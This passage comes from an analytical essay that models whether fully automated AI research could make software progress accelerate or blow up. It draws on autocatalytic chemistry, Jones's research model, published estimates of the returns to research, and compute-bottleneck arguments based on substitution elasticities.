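Product inhibition can have the same effect. If most of the catalysts and most of the templates in a hypercycle are stuck in pairs, the free amount of each rises only with the square root of its total, x. The speed of growth depends on the two free amounts multiplied together, so it is proportional to x, and growth is again exponential.

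Hyperbolic growth may still occur over a limited range. In a recorded interview, Eigen said that experimental data had fitted a hyperbolic law and ruled out an exponential one, but that the real quantity could not go to infinity. Ord interprets blow-up in models of AI the same way.

### Growth when the whole system grows

Living cells are full of reactions in which two ingredients have to meet, and yet populations of bacteria grow exponentially. Lin, Kussell and colleagues (2020), in *Origin of exponential growth in nonlinear reaction networks*, explain this with a condition on scale. If the amount of every component doubles, the total output of every reaction must double too. (They also require that the reactions vary smoothly and that each one stops when an ingredient runs out.)

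Mass action in a fixed vessel breaks this condition, because doubling two ingredients quadruples the encounters between them. But a cell expands as its contents grow. If the contents and the volume both double, the concentrations stay the same, so each reaction runs at the same rate per unit volume and its total speed doubles. For 2X → 3X with n molecules in a volume V, the total speed is kV(n/V)². If V is proportional to n, so is the total speed, and the reaction grows exponentially instead of blowing up as it would in a fixed vessel.

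The general argument separates a system's size from its composition, which is each component's share of the total. Under the scale condition, the growth rate depends only on the composition. Since every share lies between 0 and 1, the growth rate has an upper limit, and the size can't blow up. If the composition settles down or cycles regularly, the average growth rate settles too, and the system grows exponentially in the long run, though the rate can also be zero or negative. Lin and colleagues found an exception in which one component after another dominates for longer and longer periods, so the average never settles. Even then, the upper limit on the growth rate still holds.

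Gagrani, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Topological bounds on the dynamical growth rate of chemical reaction networks*, calculate the upper limit on growth. Their simplest example has two reactions, A → B and B → 2A. They calculate the ratio of production to consumption for each component, and look for the mix of reaction speeds that makes the lower ratio as high as possible. If the first reaction runs √2 times as fast as the second, both ratios are √2, or about 1.41, and any other mix lowers one of them. With both rate constants at 1, the growth rate can't exceed 41% per unit of time, and this network reaches that limit. Faster reactions would raise the figure, but growth would remain exponential. The researchers also show that a network needs autocatalysis to grow in this way, though autocatalysis doesn't guarantee growth.

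In *Large-deviations theory for growing chemical reaction networks* (2026), Gagrani, Madrid and Kobayashi recover the fixed-volume equations as the limit of the growing-volume ones for very dilute mixtures, in which the reacting molecules take up almost no room. As a hypercycle multiplied, its molecules would eventually take up substantial room. If the volume is a fixed part plus a part proportional to n, the equation has the same form as the one for catalysts that fill up, and growth changes from hyperbolic to exponential.

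### How far the match with AI research goes

The mathematics of self-amplification also applies outside chemistry. Blanco and González (2026) note in *Optimization of Kinetic-Stoichiometric Growth Bounds over Autocatalytic Subnetworks* that closely related questions arise in production economies and innovation systems. The parts of an autocatalytic network correspond roughly to parts of AI research as follows.

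| Chemistry | AI research | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Hardware | Food turns into product, while chips remain after use |
| Catalyst | AI researchers | A catalyst stays the same, while AI researchers can improve |
| Pieces that join without a template | Research by people | People's output also changes over time |
| Product inhibition | Duplicated work | Chemistry fixes the exponent at 1/2, while duplication can have any strength |

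The third row helps explain why feedback can be hard to see. Bag and von Kiedrowski write the total speed of template production as ac^p + b, where b is the part that needs no template. In the first DNA system, b was large enough to hide the feedback. Similarly, while people still do most of the research, a smooth record of AI progress could hide a real contribution from automated researchers.

Full catalysts have a plausible counterpart in AI research too. If every AI researcher became more productive in proportion to the number of others, research would resemble a hypercycle. But each researcher can read and use only so many results in a day. Once researchers reach that limit, extra colleagues no longer make them more productive, and this source of hyperbolic growth disappears. Ord's example, in which researchers learn from one another with logarithmic gains, lies between the two cases.

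The match is weakest for ideas. A food molecule built into one copy can't be built into another, but a better training method can be used on every chip at once without being used up. A fixed stock of chips therefore doesn't stop software from improving in the way that a fixed stock of food stops a reaction, although it may slow research for other reasons. The scale condition can also fail, because doubling the number of chips and AI researchers might double the number of improvements, and each improvement would apply to twice as many chips. The proof that cells can't blow up therefore doesn't carry over to software. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry mention a similar contrast from the economist Brian Arthur, who associates diminishing returns with resource-based firms and increasing returns with knowledge-based ones.

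AI research also has nothing like the law of mass action. That law holds because molecules in a stirred liquid meet at random, and it lets a chemist find the exponent in a rate equation by counting the molecules that react in a step. Researchers, by contrast, choose what to work on and whose results to read. *Mathematical Analysis of a Prototypical Autocatalytic Reaction Network* (Skorb and Semenov, 2019) points out that even in chemistry, whole networks often depart from simple powers.

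A square-root law in research would therefore not settle whether growth is parabolic. Suppose the number of AI researchers is proportional to the software level A, but duplicated work means that the number of new ideas per month rises only with √A. If each idea adds a fixed amount to A, then dA/dt = k√A, and the growth exponent is 1/2, as it is for sticky templates. If each idea raises A by a fixed percentage, then dA/dt = kA√A, so the exponent is 3/2 and the equation blows up. Real research could fall between these cases or outside them, depending on how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves.

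## Returns to research and their measured size in software

An economic model splits the growth exponent of AI research into two parts: how much researchers get in one another's way, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Historical records contain some information about both.

### Jones's model of research

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995. In an earlier theory by Paul Romer, a fixed number of researchers raised the level of technology by the same percentage every year, so doubling their number would permanently double the growth rate. In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to measure returns to research, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimate that US research effort grew by 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, a nearly 30-fold increase. Under Romer's theory, the growth rate of total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined,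 should also have risen 30-fold, but productivity grew by an average of only 1.41% a year over the period.

Jones's equation, written here for software, is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δL^λ A^(−β)

The duplication parameter λ describes how the rate of progress changes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a month. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.41 times as much, because some of them try the same ideas or have to wait for one another's results.

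The difficulty parameter β describes how past progress affects further growth in the software level. If β is 0, a team of fixed size keeps raising the level by the same percentage every month, as in Romer's theory. If β is 1, the team adds the same fixed amount every month, so the growth rate halves each time the software level doubles. If β is 3, each doubling cuts the growth rate to an eighth.

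Now suppose the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n. This pushes the growth rate of A up by λn a year, while harder ideas push it down by β times the growth rate of A. Growth is steady when the two effects cancel:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × n

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research from the first section. Economists call this kind of model "semi-endogenous" because research inside the model produces the growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the workforce grows, which is set outside the model. If the workforce stops growing, technology keeps improving forever, but at a rate that falls towards zero.

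### Putting AI researchers into the model

Full automation changes where the workforce comes from. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of research labour is the hardware C multiplied by the software level, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed stock of hardware, this is the power law from the section on single feedback loops, with a growth exponent of p = 1 + λ − β. Each 1% rise in the software level adds 1% to the AI workforce, which raises the growth rate by λ%. It also makes the next ideas harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β%. The equation therefore blows up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. (If β were zero or negative, ideas would not be getting harder to find, and any positive λ would be enough.)

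The returns to research, r, are the ratio of λ to β and determine whether the equation blows up. The date depends on the difference between λ and β, so two loops with the same r can blow up at different times. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 and the growth exponent is 1.5. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.15, r is again 2, but the exponent is 1.15. If growth starts at 50% a year, the first loop blows up after 4 years and the second after more than 13.

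### When returns are below 1

With r below 1 and a fixed stock of chips, software growth slows down. AI companies keep buying chips, however. Suppose the hardware grows at a steady rate g, and call the growth rate of software s. The AI workforce then grows at g + s, and steady growth requires

s = r(g + s), which gives s = rg/(1 − r)

If the workforce grew only as fast as the hardware, software would grow at rg. Feedback multiplies this by 1/(1 − r). Software growth of rg enlarges the workforce, which adds r²g to software growth, then r³g, and so on. Since r is below 1, these additions shrink and their sum is finite.

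At r = 0.7, the multiplier is 3.3. If hardware grows at 60% a year, software grows at 42% without the feedback and at 140% with it. The multiplier is 2 at r = 0.5 and 10 at r = 0.9, so a small error in r changes the multiplier greatly close to the threshold.

The growth rate does not jump to its new level. In this model it follows the logistic equation

ds/dt = s[λg − (β − λ)s]

With λ = 0.7, β = 1 and hardware again growing at 60% a year, software growth that starts at 42% reaches 70% after about two years and 126% after about seven. Growth accelerates for years but never blows up. A loop with r slightly above 1 on a fixed stock of chips could accelerate much more slowly. If λ is 1 and β is 0.95, growth that starts at 42% reaches only 49% after seven years, and the blow-up comes after 48 years. For a government preparing for the next decade, how fast hardware is growing may matter more than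 whether r is 0.7 or 1.05.

### How economists estimate r

The steady-growth formula also gives the simplest estimate of r, which is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. For the US economy, this is 1.41 divided by 5.15, or 0.27.

The standard reference is Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research effort as spending on research divided by researchers' wages, and found that steady progress has required more and more of it in fields from farming to drug development. Assuming λ is 1, they estimated β at 3.1 for the whole economy, which makes r about 0.32. For computer chips, their estimate of β was only 0.2, which makes r about 5. Chip design also needed far more researchers over time, but chips improved much faster than research effort grew. Returns to research can thus differ about 15-fold, so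 an estimate for one field is poor evidence about another.

Dividing growth rates to estimate r works well only when both quantities grow steadily. In Jones's model, for example, a team of constant size keeps making progress while its research effort grows by 0% a year, so the division would give infinity whatever the true value of r.

Estimating λ and β separately is much harder than estimating their ratio. If effort and technology both grow along smooth exponential curves, many pairs of λ and β with the right ratio fit equally well. Erdil and colleagues found that the two series in Bloom's data for the US economy are so closely correlated (0.974) that 66 yearly observations hold only about as much information on the separate parameters as three independent ones. When they refitted the data with random fluctuations included, they estimated r at 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06 if λ is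 positive. The separate estimates were less precise, with β at 5.4 (standard error 2.5) and λ at 1.3 (standard error 0.8).

They could not even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that adding researchers makes no difference to productivity. Hardly anyone believes this, but the result shows that Bloom's estimate relies on a reasonable assumption, not drawn from the data, that this measure of research effort drives productivity.

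### Estimates for software

The best software data come from chess. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change and record how much it improves the program's Elo rating. Erdil and colleagues equated 99 Elo points with a doubling of the computer's speed, so a change worth 99 points counts as a doubling of software efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran. Their estimate of r, from data beginning in 2013, was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true value exceeds 1 is about 13%.

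The same researchers' central estimates were above 1 in all four of the other fields they studied: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming, and programs that solve satisfiability problems, a kind of logic puzzle. But for each field they had only a single average rate of software progress, which they combined with a vague starting guess about the parameters and a count of publishing authors. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of this work, gives more weight to the chess result because the data are much better, and calls it weak evidence against runaway growth.

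Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) estimated r at between 1 and 4 from the doubling times of several kinds of software and the growth of research inputs. Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) has a median of 1.2. It acknowledges that both works draw heavily on these 2024 estimates, so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

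Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) applied much the same statistical method to three fields of AI, including language models, which the earlier estimates had not covered. It again used publication records to measure research effort, and assumed that software had improved at a constant rate. Language models had the highest estimate, 1.89, and were the only field whose entire 90% range lay above 1.

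The newest estimates are closer to the threshold. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation that counts computing power as well as people. They assumed that software efficiency and both inputs triple each year, which gives an r of about 1. In October, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimated an r of 1.07 for the efficiency of running finished models, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52.

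| Source | Field | Central r | Range | Measure of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | US economy | 0.32 | – | Spending divided by wages |
| Bloom and colleagues | Computer chips | 5 | – | Spending divided by wages |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) | Tests of proposed changes |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | – | 1–4 | Growth of research inputs |
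| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) | Publication records |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) | Publication records |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | About 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 (90%) | Publication records |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Leading AI companies | About 1 | – | Staff and computing power |

GovAI calculated what Ho and Whitfill's figures would mean if AI took over all research. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of the software level takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises more than tenfold after nine doublings, or about 17 months, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. In the equation, the blow-up comes less than two months later.

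The timing in this calculation is much less certain than the direction. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas studies across many fields, summarised by Erdil and colleagues, have found fairly strong diminishing returns when more people work in parallel. The data constrain the ratio of λ to β more tightly than either value alone, and a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.36 would give practically the same r. With those values, a tenfold speed-up would take 24 doublings and about 44 months. The evidence on r is therefore compatible with a society having less than a year and a half to adapt, or well over three years.

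### Who counts as a researcher

For every estimate in the table, someone had to decide whose work to count. Bloom and colleagues had a good record of the falling price of artificial light, but they gave up on the case because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and light-emitting diodes had all contributed to the fall, and they saw no way to add up all the research behind them.

AI has the same problem. Residual connections, which give information a shortcut past some of a neural network's layers, came from computer vision and are now standard in language models. Counting only language researchers leaves out the people who developed these connections, but counting everyone in computer vision includes a lot of work that never helped language models.

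The estimate of r depends heavily on which staff are counted. In Tadepalli's figures, staff numbers at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, while research and engineering staff across the sector have grown about 23% a year. Tadepalli's central figure for software progress, 2.5-fold a year, gives an r of 1.07 with the first measure and about 4.4 with the second. A narrow count of researchers tends to make r look low because small new groups grow fast from almost nothing. Ho and Whitfill think their company-based figures may be too low for this reason.

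A headcount also treats all staff alike. Company totals include people who do no research, and people hired in a boom may each contribute less than the founding members. If new hires are less productive, effective research effort has grown more slowly than the headcount, and the true r is higher than the estimate. The true r is lower than the estimate if new tools have made each person more productive, which is increasingly likely as staff hand work to AI agents.

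The chess study measures effort by the number of tests instead of headcount. This measure has a related weakness, because it combines developers' ideas with the computing time needed to try them. An automated workforce on a fixed stock of chips could quickly add ideas but could not add tests as easily.

### Hardware that grew alongside staff

While AI companies were hiring, they were also buying chips. If some software progress came from the extra experiments those chips allowed, an estimate that counts only people wrongly attributes that progress to the people.

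Ho and Whitfill tried to separate the two with figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. With continuous compounding, its staff grew at about 85% a year, its spending on computing at 130%, and software efficiency at 110%. Counting staff alone gives an r of 110/85, or about 1.3. But they estimated that about two thirds of research spending went on computing. If a company spends its money well, each input's share of spending reflects how much it contributes. Research effort then grew at two thirds of 130% plus one third of 85%, or about 115% a year, which lowers r to about 0.96.

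The correction is larger when the stock of chips stops growing. With these shares, a 1% increase in labour alone raises research effort by only a third of 1%, so an automated workforce would need an r above 3, instead of 1, for its progress to accelerate. None of Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates is close to 3, and only the range for language models extends above it, to 3.21.

This correction could be too harsh or too lenient, because it assumes that labour can make up for missing computing power at a moderate and constant rate. The next section examines that assumption. Even so, the correction shows that the result depends heavily on labour's share, which the basic model leaves implicit. An r of 1.89 means strong acceleration on the usual reading, but slowing growth if labour's share is one third.

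In its summary of the 2024 work, Epoch AI raised the concern that better hardware may let researchers test ideas they otherwise could not, since hardware and software have historically improved at similar speeds. GovAI agrees that this would bias estimates of r upwards. If hardware were fixed or grew slowly, returns would be lower than the historical record suggests.

### Disagreement over the pace of software progress

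The other half of the calculation, the growth of software efficiency, is no more certain. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they usually compare models' performance with the computing power that went into them and attribute any improvement that computing power doesn't explain to better software. Since 2024, public figures on the computing power behind leading models have also become less reliable.

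The next table shows how much this matters by varying only the pace of software progress, with research effort growing 2.4-fold a year in every case. Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues collected most of these rates from earlier work, and GovAI uses the one based on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

| Measure of software progress | Yearly factor | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining gains that work equally well at any scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
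| Computing needed to train an image classifier | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Computing needed to pretrain a language model, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Computing needed to run open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| All software gains, lower estimate | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Training efficiency that doubles every 4.5 months | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| All software gains, higher estimate | 10 | 2.7 |

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The lowest rate is so far below the rest because it leaves out improvements that help only on large amounts of hardware. The other rates measure different things: training a model from scratch, running a finished one, or everything a company does to improve its models.

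The data also cover different periods, since the record of language-model pretraining goes back to 2012 and the figure for staff growth starts in late 2022. If the research workforce grew more slowly in the earlier period, dividing by recent growth makes the estimate of r too low. A careful estimate would measure the progress and effort of the same people over the same years, but no public dataset on the leading companies includes both.

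Even so, five of the seven measures in the table give an r between 1 and 2.1, well above the 0.3 that Bloom and colleagues found for the whole economy. Someone who expects returns to software research to be that low has to argue that most of the measured progress depends on growing hardware, or that an automated workforce would be much less useful than its size suggests.

### Applying human returns to AI researchers

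The step from human to automated research relies on the equation L = CA, in which doubling the software level doubles the workforce. This is right if A measures how efficiently a company can run its AI researchers. Most estimates for AI instead measure how efficiently a company can train a model, which may improve at a different speed. Suppose that training becomes ten times as efficient, while the same chips can run only five times as many researchers of the same quality. The workforce then grows as A to the power 0.7, and an r of 1.26 shrinks to an effective 0.88. If running efficiency improves faster than training efficiency, the effective r is instead higher than the estimate. The chess estimate has an advantage here because it measures the efficiency of running a program, though that program only plays chess.

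Jones's model also treats the quality and quantity of researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli illustrates the problem with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which seems implausible however many there are. For the same reason, more copies of a mediocre automated researcher might help little.

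This objection can also support acceleration. If a few outstanding researchers contribute more than any number of average ones, then software that makes AI researchers more capable adds more to research than a count of workers would show. GovAI gives this as a reason why r could be higher than estimated. But Ho and Whitfill add that if researchers measured progress by intelligence instead of efficiency, they might find much slower growth, which would lower r.

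A third difficulty is that economists have mostly tested the model on workforces that grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an automated one could grow 100-fold in months or a few years. A constant λ means that every doubling of the workforce brings the same proportional gain, however large the workforce already is. The model therefore implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though some experiments take days and some ideas depend on the results of earlier ones.

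Philip Trammell, an economist who works on growth and AI, has proposed an equation that avoids this by making the gain from extra researchers depend on the current level of the software. Beyond some point, a larger workforce makes almost no difference until the software has improved. This is more realistic, but it adds a parameter that must be estimated from data that are barely enough to estimate the existing ones. Under this equation, r, a measure of long-run growth, is also of little use for predicting the first weeks or months after automation.

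### The case for higher returns

People who expect acceleration have replies to several of these objections. GovAI points out that most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as further training on difficult tasks and better software that lets models use tools. Recent AI systems owe a lot to such improvements, so estimates that omit them understate software progress. Researchers might also need less computing power than in the past if they learned to use small experiments to predict what will work in large ones, or turned to improvements that need no experiments.

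Epoch AI adds that AI progress as a whole can accelerate without r exceeding 1, because hardware is not in fact fixed. If hardware grows steadily, the multiplier implies that an r of 0.83, as in chess, would make software grow almost six times as fast as it would without the feedback. Forethought is a research organisation whose staff, including Davidson, have done much to develop the case for a software-driven explosion. Even so, its *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop alone could keep progress accelerating at about 50%.

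The reply about later training stages seems the strongest because it concerns progress that has already happened. But it adjusts only the numerator of r. The same companies also greatly increased the staff and computing power they devote to those stages, so a fair estimate would have to add that effort to the denominator. The other replies mostly describe what researchers might achieve in future. They are good reasons not to treat an estimate of 0.8 or 0.9 as proof that growth will slow, but they do not establish that r is above 1.

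### Experiments that could narrow the range

More years of data might not solve the problem. Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the workforce CA grows at the same rate as the software level A, so dividing one growth rate by the other gives 1, whatever the true returns are. During the shift to automation, the method is unreliable because it assumes steady growth in research effort, while the companies' use of AI labour is rising at a rate that headcounts don't measure.

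Ho and Whitfill therefore argue for experiments. One would train models with old and new methods on old and new data, to find out how much of the measured software progress came from better data. If much of it did, they think a software-driven explosion would be less likely. In another, a company would give its researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how many useful improvements they find. If those with small budgets did nearly as well as the rest, limited computing power would be less of an obstacle. A third kind would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in larger ones.

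Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving different teams random amounts of both labour and computing power. Since that is expensive, a company could use AI agents in place of the extra people. A still cheaper option is to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their guesses would be weak evidence, but they would come from people who make such decisions with real budgets.

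Experiments of this kind are better suited to finding λ than β. If a company doubled the number of agents on a project and got 1.4 times as many improvements, λ would be about 0.5 over that range. Finding β requires comparing what the same effort achieves at different levels of software, before and after the easier ideas are gone. A company could approximate this by repeating a standard research task on each new version of its training code, with the same agents and computing budget, and recording the percentage gain each time.

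Companies could also release figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the computing power used to train models since 2024, and for research spending divided among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Outsiders could then calculate the growth of research effort instead of guessing it from headcounts. They would find it harder to test whether improvements hold up in the largest training runs, because that takes as much computing power as training a leading model, and only a few companies have that much.

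## Computing power as a limit on research speed

Testing an idea for a better training method usually requires training a model. If a company's stock of chips is fixed, adding automated researchers doesn't give it more computing power for these experiments. The previous section's correction for hardware, which raised the r needed for acceleration from 1 to 3, assumed that extra labour could make up for missing experiments at a moderate, constant rate. If labour is a better or worse substitute than that, the feedback loop behaves differently.

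### Research effort from labour and experiments

Economists often combine two inputs with a constant-elasticity production function. Let L be research labour and E experimental computing power, each as a multiple of today's amount. Research effort is then

F = [wE^ρ + (1 − w)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the importance of computing power today. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Effort then takes the place of the number of researchers in Jones's equation:

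dA/dt = δF^λ A^(1−β)

The next table gives research effort, as a multiple of today's, when labour grows and experimental computing power stays the same. Both inputs have a weight of one half.

| Labour | σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | σ = 0.91 (ρ = −0.1) | σ = 1 (ρ = 0) | σ = 1.25 (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10.4 | 17.6 | 31.6 | 96 |
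| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 23.6 | 109 | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | No limit | No limit |

When σ is above 1, labour can eventually substitute for more experiments. Effort ends up proportional to labour, the growth exponent is 1 + λ − β as before, and the solution blows up if r is above 1.

When σ is exactly 1, the function becomes E^w L^(1−w). Each tenfold increase in labour multiplies effort by the same factor, which is 3.2 with equal weights. A blow-up then requires r above 1/(1 − w), which is 2 with equal weights and 3 if labour's weight is one third, as in the previous section's correction.

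When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits research effort. With ρ = −0.2, the labour term L^ρ falls from 1 today to 0.25 with 1,000 times the labour, and approaches zero as labour grows without limit. That leaves only the computing term, 0.5, in the brackets, and 0.5^(−5) is 32. Without more experimental computing power, research effort therefore can't exceed 32 times today's level, however many AI researchers the company runs.

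In the first row, effort ranges only from 2.4 to 3.6, so a company that had multiplied its research labour by ten could hardly tell from the results which column applied to it, even though the columns lead to completely different outcomes.

The cap also depends heavily on the weights. With ρ still at −0.2, it drops from 32 to 7.6 if computing power has a weight of two thirds, and rises to 243 if its weight is one third. Duplicated work lowers the gain further, because the pace of progress depends on F^λ. If λ is 0.5, a 32-fold rise in effort makes software progress only 5.7 times as fast.

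### Progress under a cap

A cap on effort does not put a ceiling on software. Once F is constant, the equation is dA/dt = cA^(1−β), where c is a constant, and for any positive β its solution is

A^β = A0^β + βct

So A^β increases linearly with time. As with a team of constant size in Jones's model, the software level grows more slowly than exponentially but without limit.

A capped loop can still produce a large burst of progress. Suppose software starts at a level of 1 and grows at 50% a year, λ and β are both 1, and effort jumps to 32 times its old level. The software level then gains 16 a year, reaching 17 after one year, 33 after two and 161 after ten. Its growth rate starts at 1,600% a year and falls back to 50% just before the end of the second year. With β at 0.5, the fall to 50% takes almost four years, and by then software has improved about 1,000-fold.

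Software growth stops accelerating well before effort nears its cap. A 1% rise in labour raises effort by a percentage equal to labour's share of the terms inside the brackets. With equal weights, this share starts at one half, and when σ is below 1 it falls as labour grows. Software growth accelerates only while r times this share is above 1.

With an r of 4 and ρ at −0.2, for example, growth accelerates until the workforce has grown 243-fold. By then, effort has risen 7.6-fold. If λ is 1, the growth rate of software peaks at slightly less than twice its starting value. With an r of 2 or less, growth slows from the start. The central estimates for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning in the previous section were all below 2.

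### Two opposite estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for AI research itself. They point out that if σ is below 1, a blow-up on fixed hardware requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. With a negative β, even a fixed human team would produce a blow-up, which they consider fairly implausible.

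Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. A company that wants to do research as cheaply as possible buys more of whichever input has become relatively cheaper. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing leads the company to use 2% more computing power per employee. Whitfill and Wu compared computing power per employee with the ratio of wages to chip rental prices, using 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

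In the first version of the model, the input is raw computing power, and σ is estimated at 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, which means labour could easily replace experiments. The second version instead uses the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning research runs about as large as the company's main training runs, to allow for the possibility that bigger models need bigger tests. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

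The two versions give different results because computing became cheaper relative to wages while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. The experiments became more expensive because training runs grew so fast. Throughout the period, companies shifted their spending from staff to computing. When buyers spend a larger share of their budget on something as it gets cheaper, they are using it in place of other things, so computing and labour come out as substitutes in the first version. When buyers spend a larger share on something as it gets more expensive, they probably can't do without it, so experiments and labour come out as complements in the second.

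The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI had spent one third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments in their data is therefore constant by assumption, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first section's estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing went to final training runs implies that research used about nine times as much computing as those runs, not one third as much. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if it were the same factor every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

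Whitfill and Wu also mention a reason to doubt the first version. If raw computing power were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not change the estimate, but doing so changes it completely. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the research computing in their data is one third of the training computing, so the added variable is part of the quantity they are trying to explain.

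They repeated the analysis with different data and assumptions. The first estimate was 2.30 for DeepMind alone, which had the best wage data, and 1.49 for the years since 2020. When they calculated computing prices differently, it was 0.89 (standard error 0.10), below the threshold. The second estimate stayed between −0.77 and 0.13. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

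### Borrowing an estimate from manufacturing

Because there is no good estimate for AI research, some people have used figures from the rest of the economy. Epoch AI cited a σ of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and, with equal weights, a cap of about 6. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, gives economic estimates for ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to caps from about 2 to about 100.

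Davidson gives several reasons why these figures may not carry over to AI. One is that most of the figures come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an automated workforce could grow by many factors of ten. This is a good reason to distrust a cap of 6, but it applies equally to the higher caps Davidson prefers, since they come from the same formula.

Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory might need years to reorganise around a sudden surplus of workers, but Davidson thinks that fast automated researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could stop unpromising experiments early, choose experiments more carefully and improve every piece of code in the training process.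 An unlimited number of them could even do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, replacing computing power entirely with labour. This is impossible in practice, but it shows that σ can't be below 1 at every scale.

Manufacturing data cover the effect of adding workers, but not of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are not much evidence, but if the median is right, improving researchers' quality within the human range would be enough to slightly exceed the cap of 5.7 that the manufacturing figure implies.

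Davidson also finds the caps implausibly low. After talking with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, he considers a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, so he puts ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0. He admits that a sceptic could accept a lower maximum. The argument also assumes equal weights for computing power and labour. If computing power has a weight of two thirds, close to its share of research spending in the previous section, a 30-fold maximum implies a ρ of about −0.12 instead of −0.2.

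Forethought adds that companies may still improve AI if some routes to doing so are blocked. They might collect better data or improve the software around a finished model. Researchers would move to whichever route used the least computing power, so a limit on experiments would stop them only if it affected every route.

In the table above, 1,000 times the labour raises effort 31.6-fold if ρ is 0 but only 10.4-fold if ρ is −0.2. This gap is larger than Davidson suggests in saying that the choice of ρ between −0.2 and 0 makes no big difference until labour has grown more than about 1,000-fold.

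He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. An increase that large probably requires a high cap, or none. If software starts out improving at 50% a year, λ is 1 and β is as low as 0.25, a company that reached a cap of 32 immediately would improve its software only 625-fold in the first year.

### When better software makes experiments cheaper

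Davidson's most important reply is that researchers need experiments, and computing power is only a means of running them. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability, so researchers can run more experiments without more chips.

Let N be the number of useful experiments that the company can run, and put N in the production function in place of E. Suppose that N is proportional to the software level A. Labour is also proportional to A once AI systems do all the research. When A doubles, both inputs double, and so does effort, because the function has constant returns to scale. This is true whatever σ is. The equation becomes

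dA/dt = kA^(1+λ−β)

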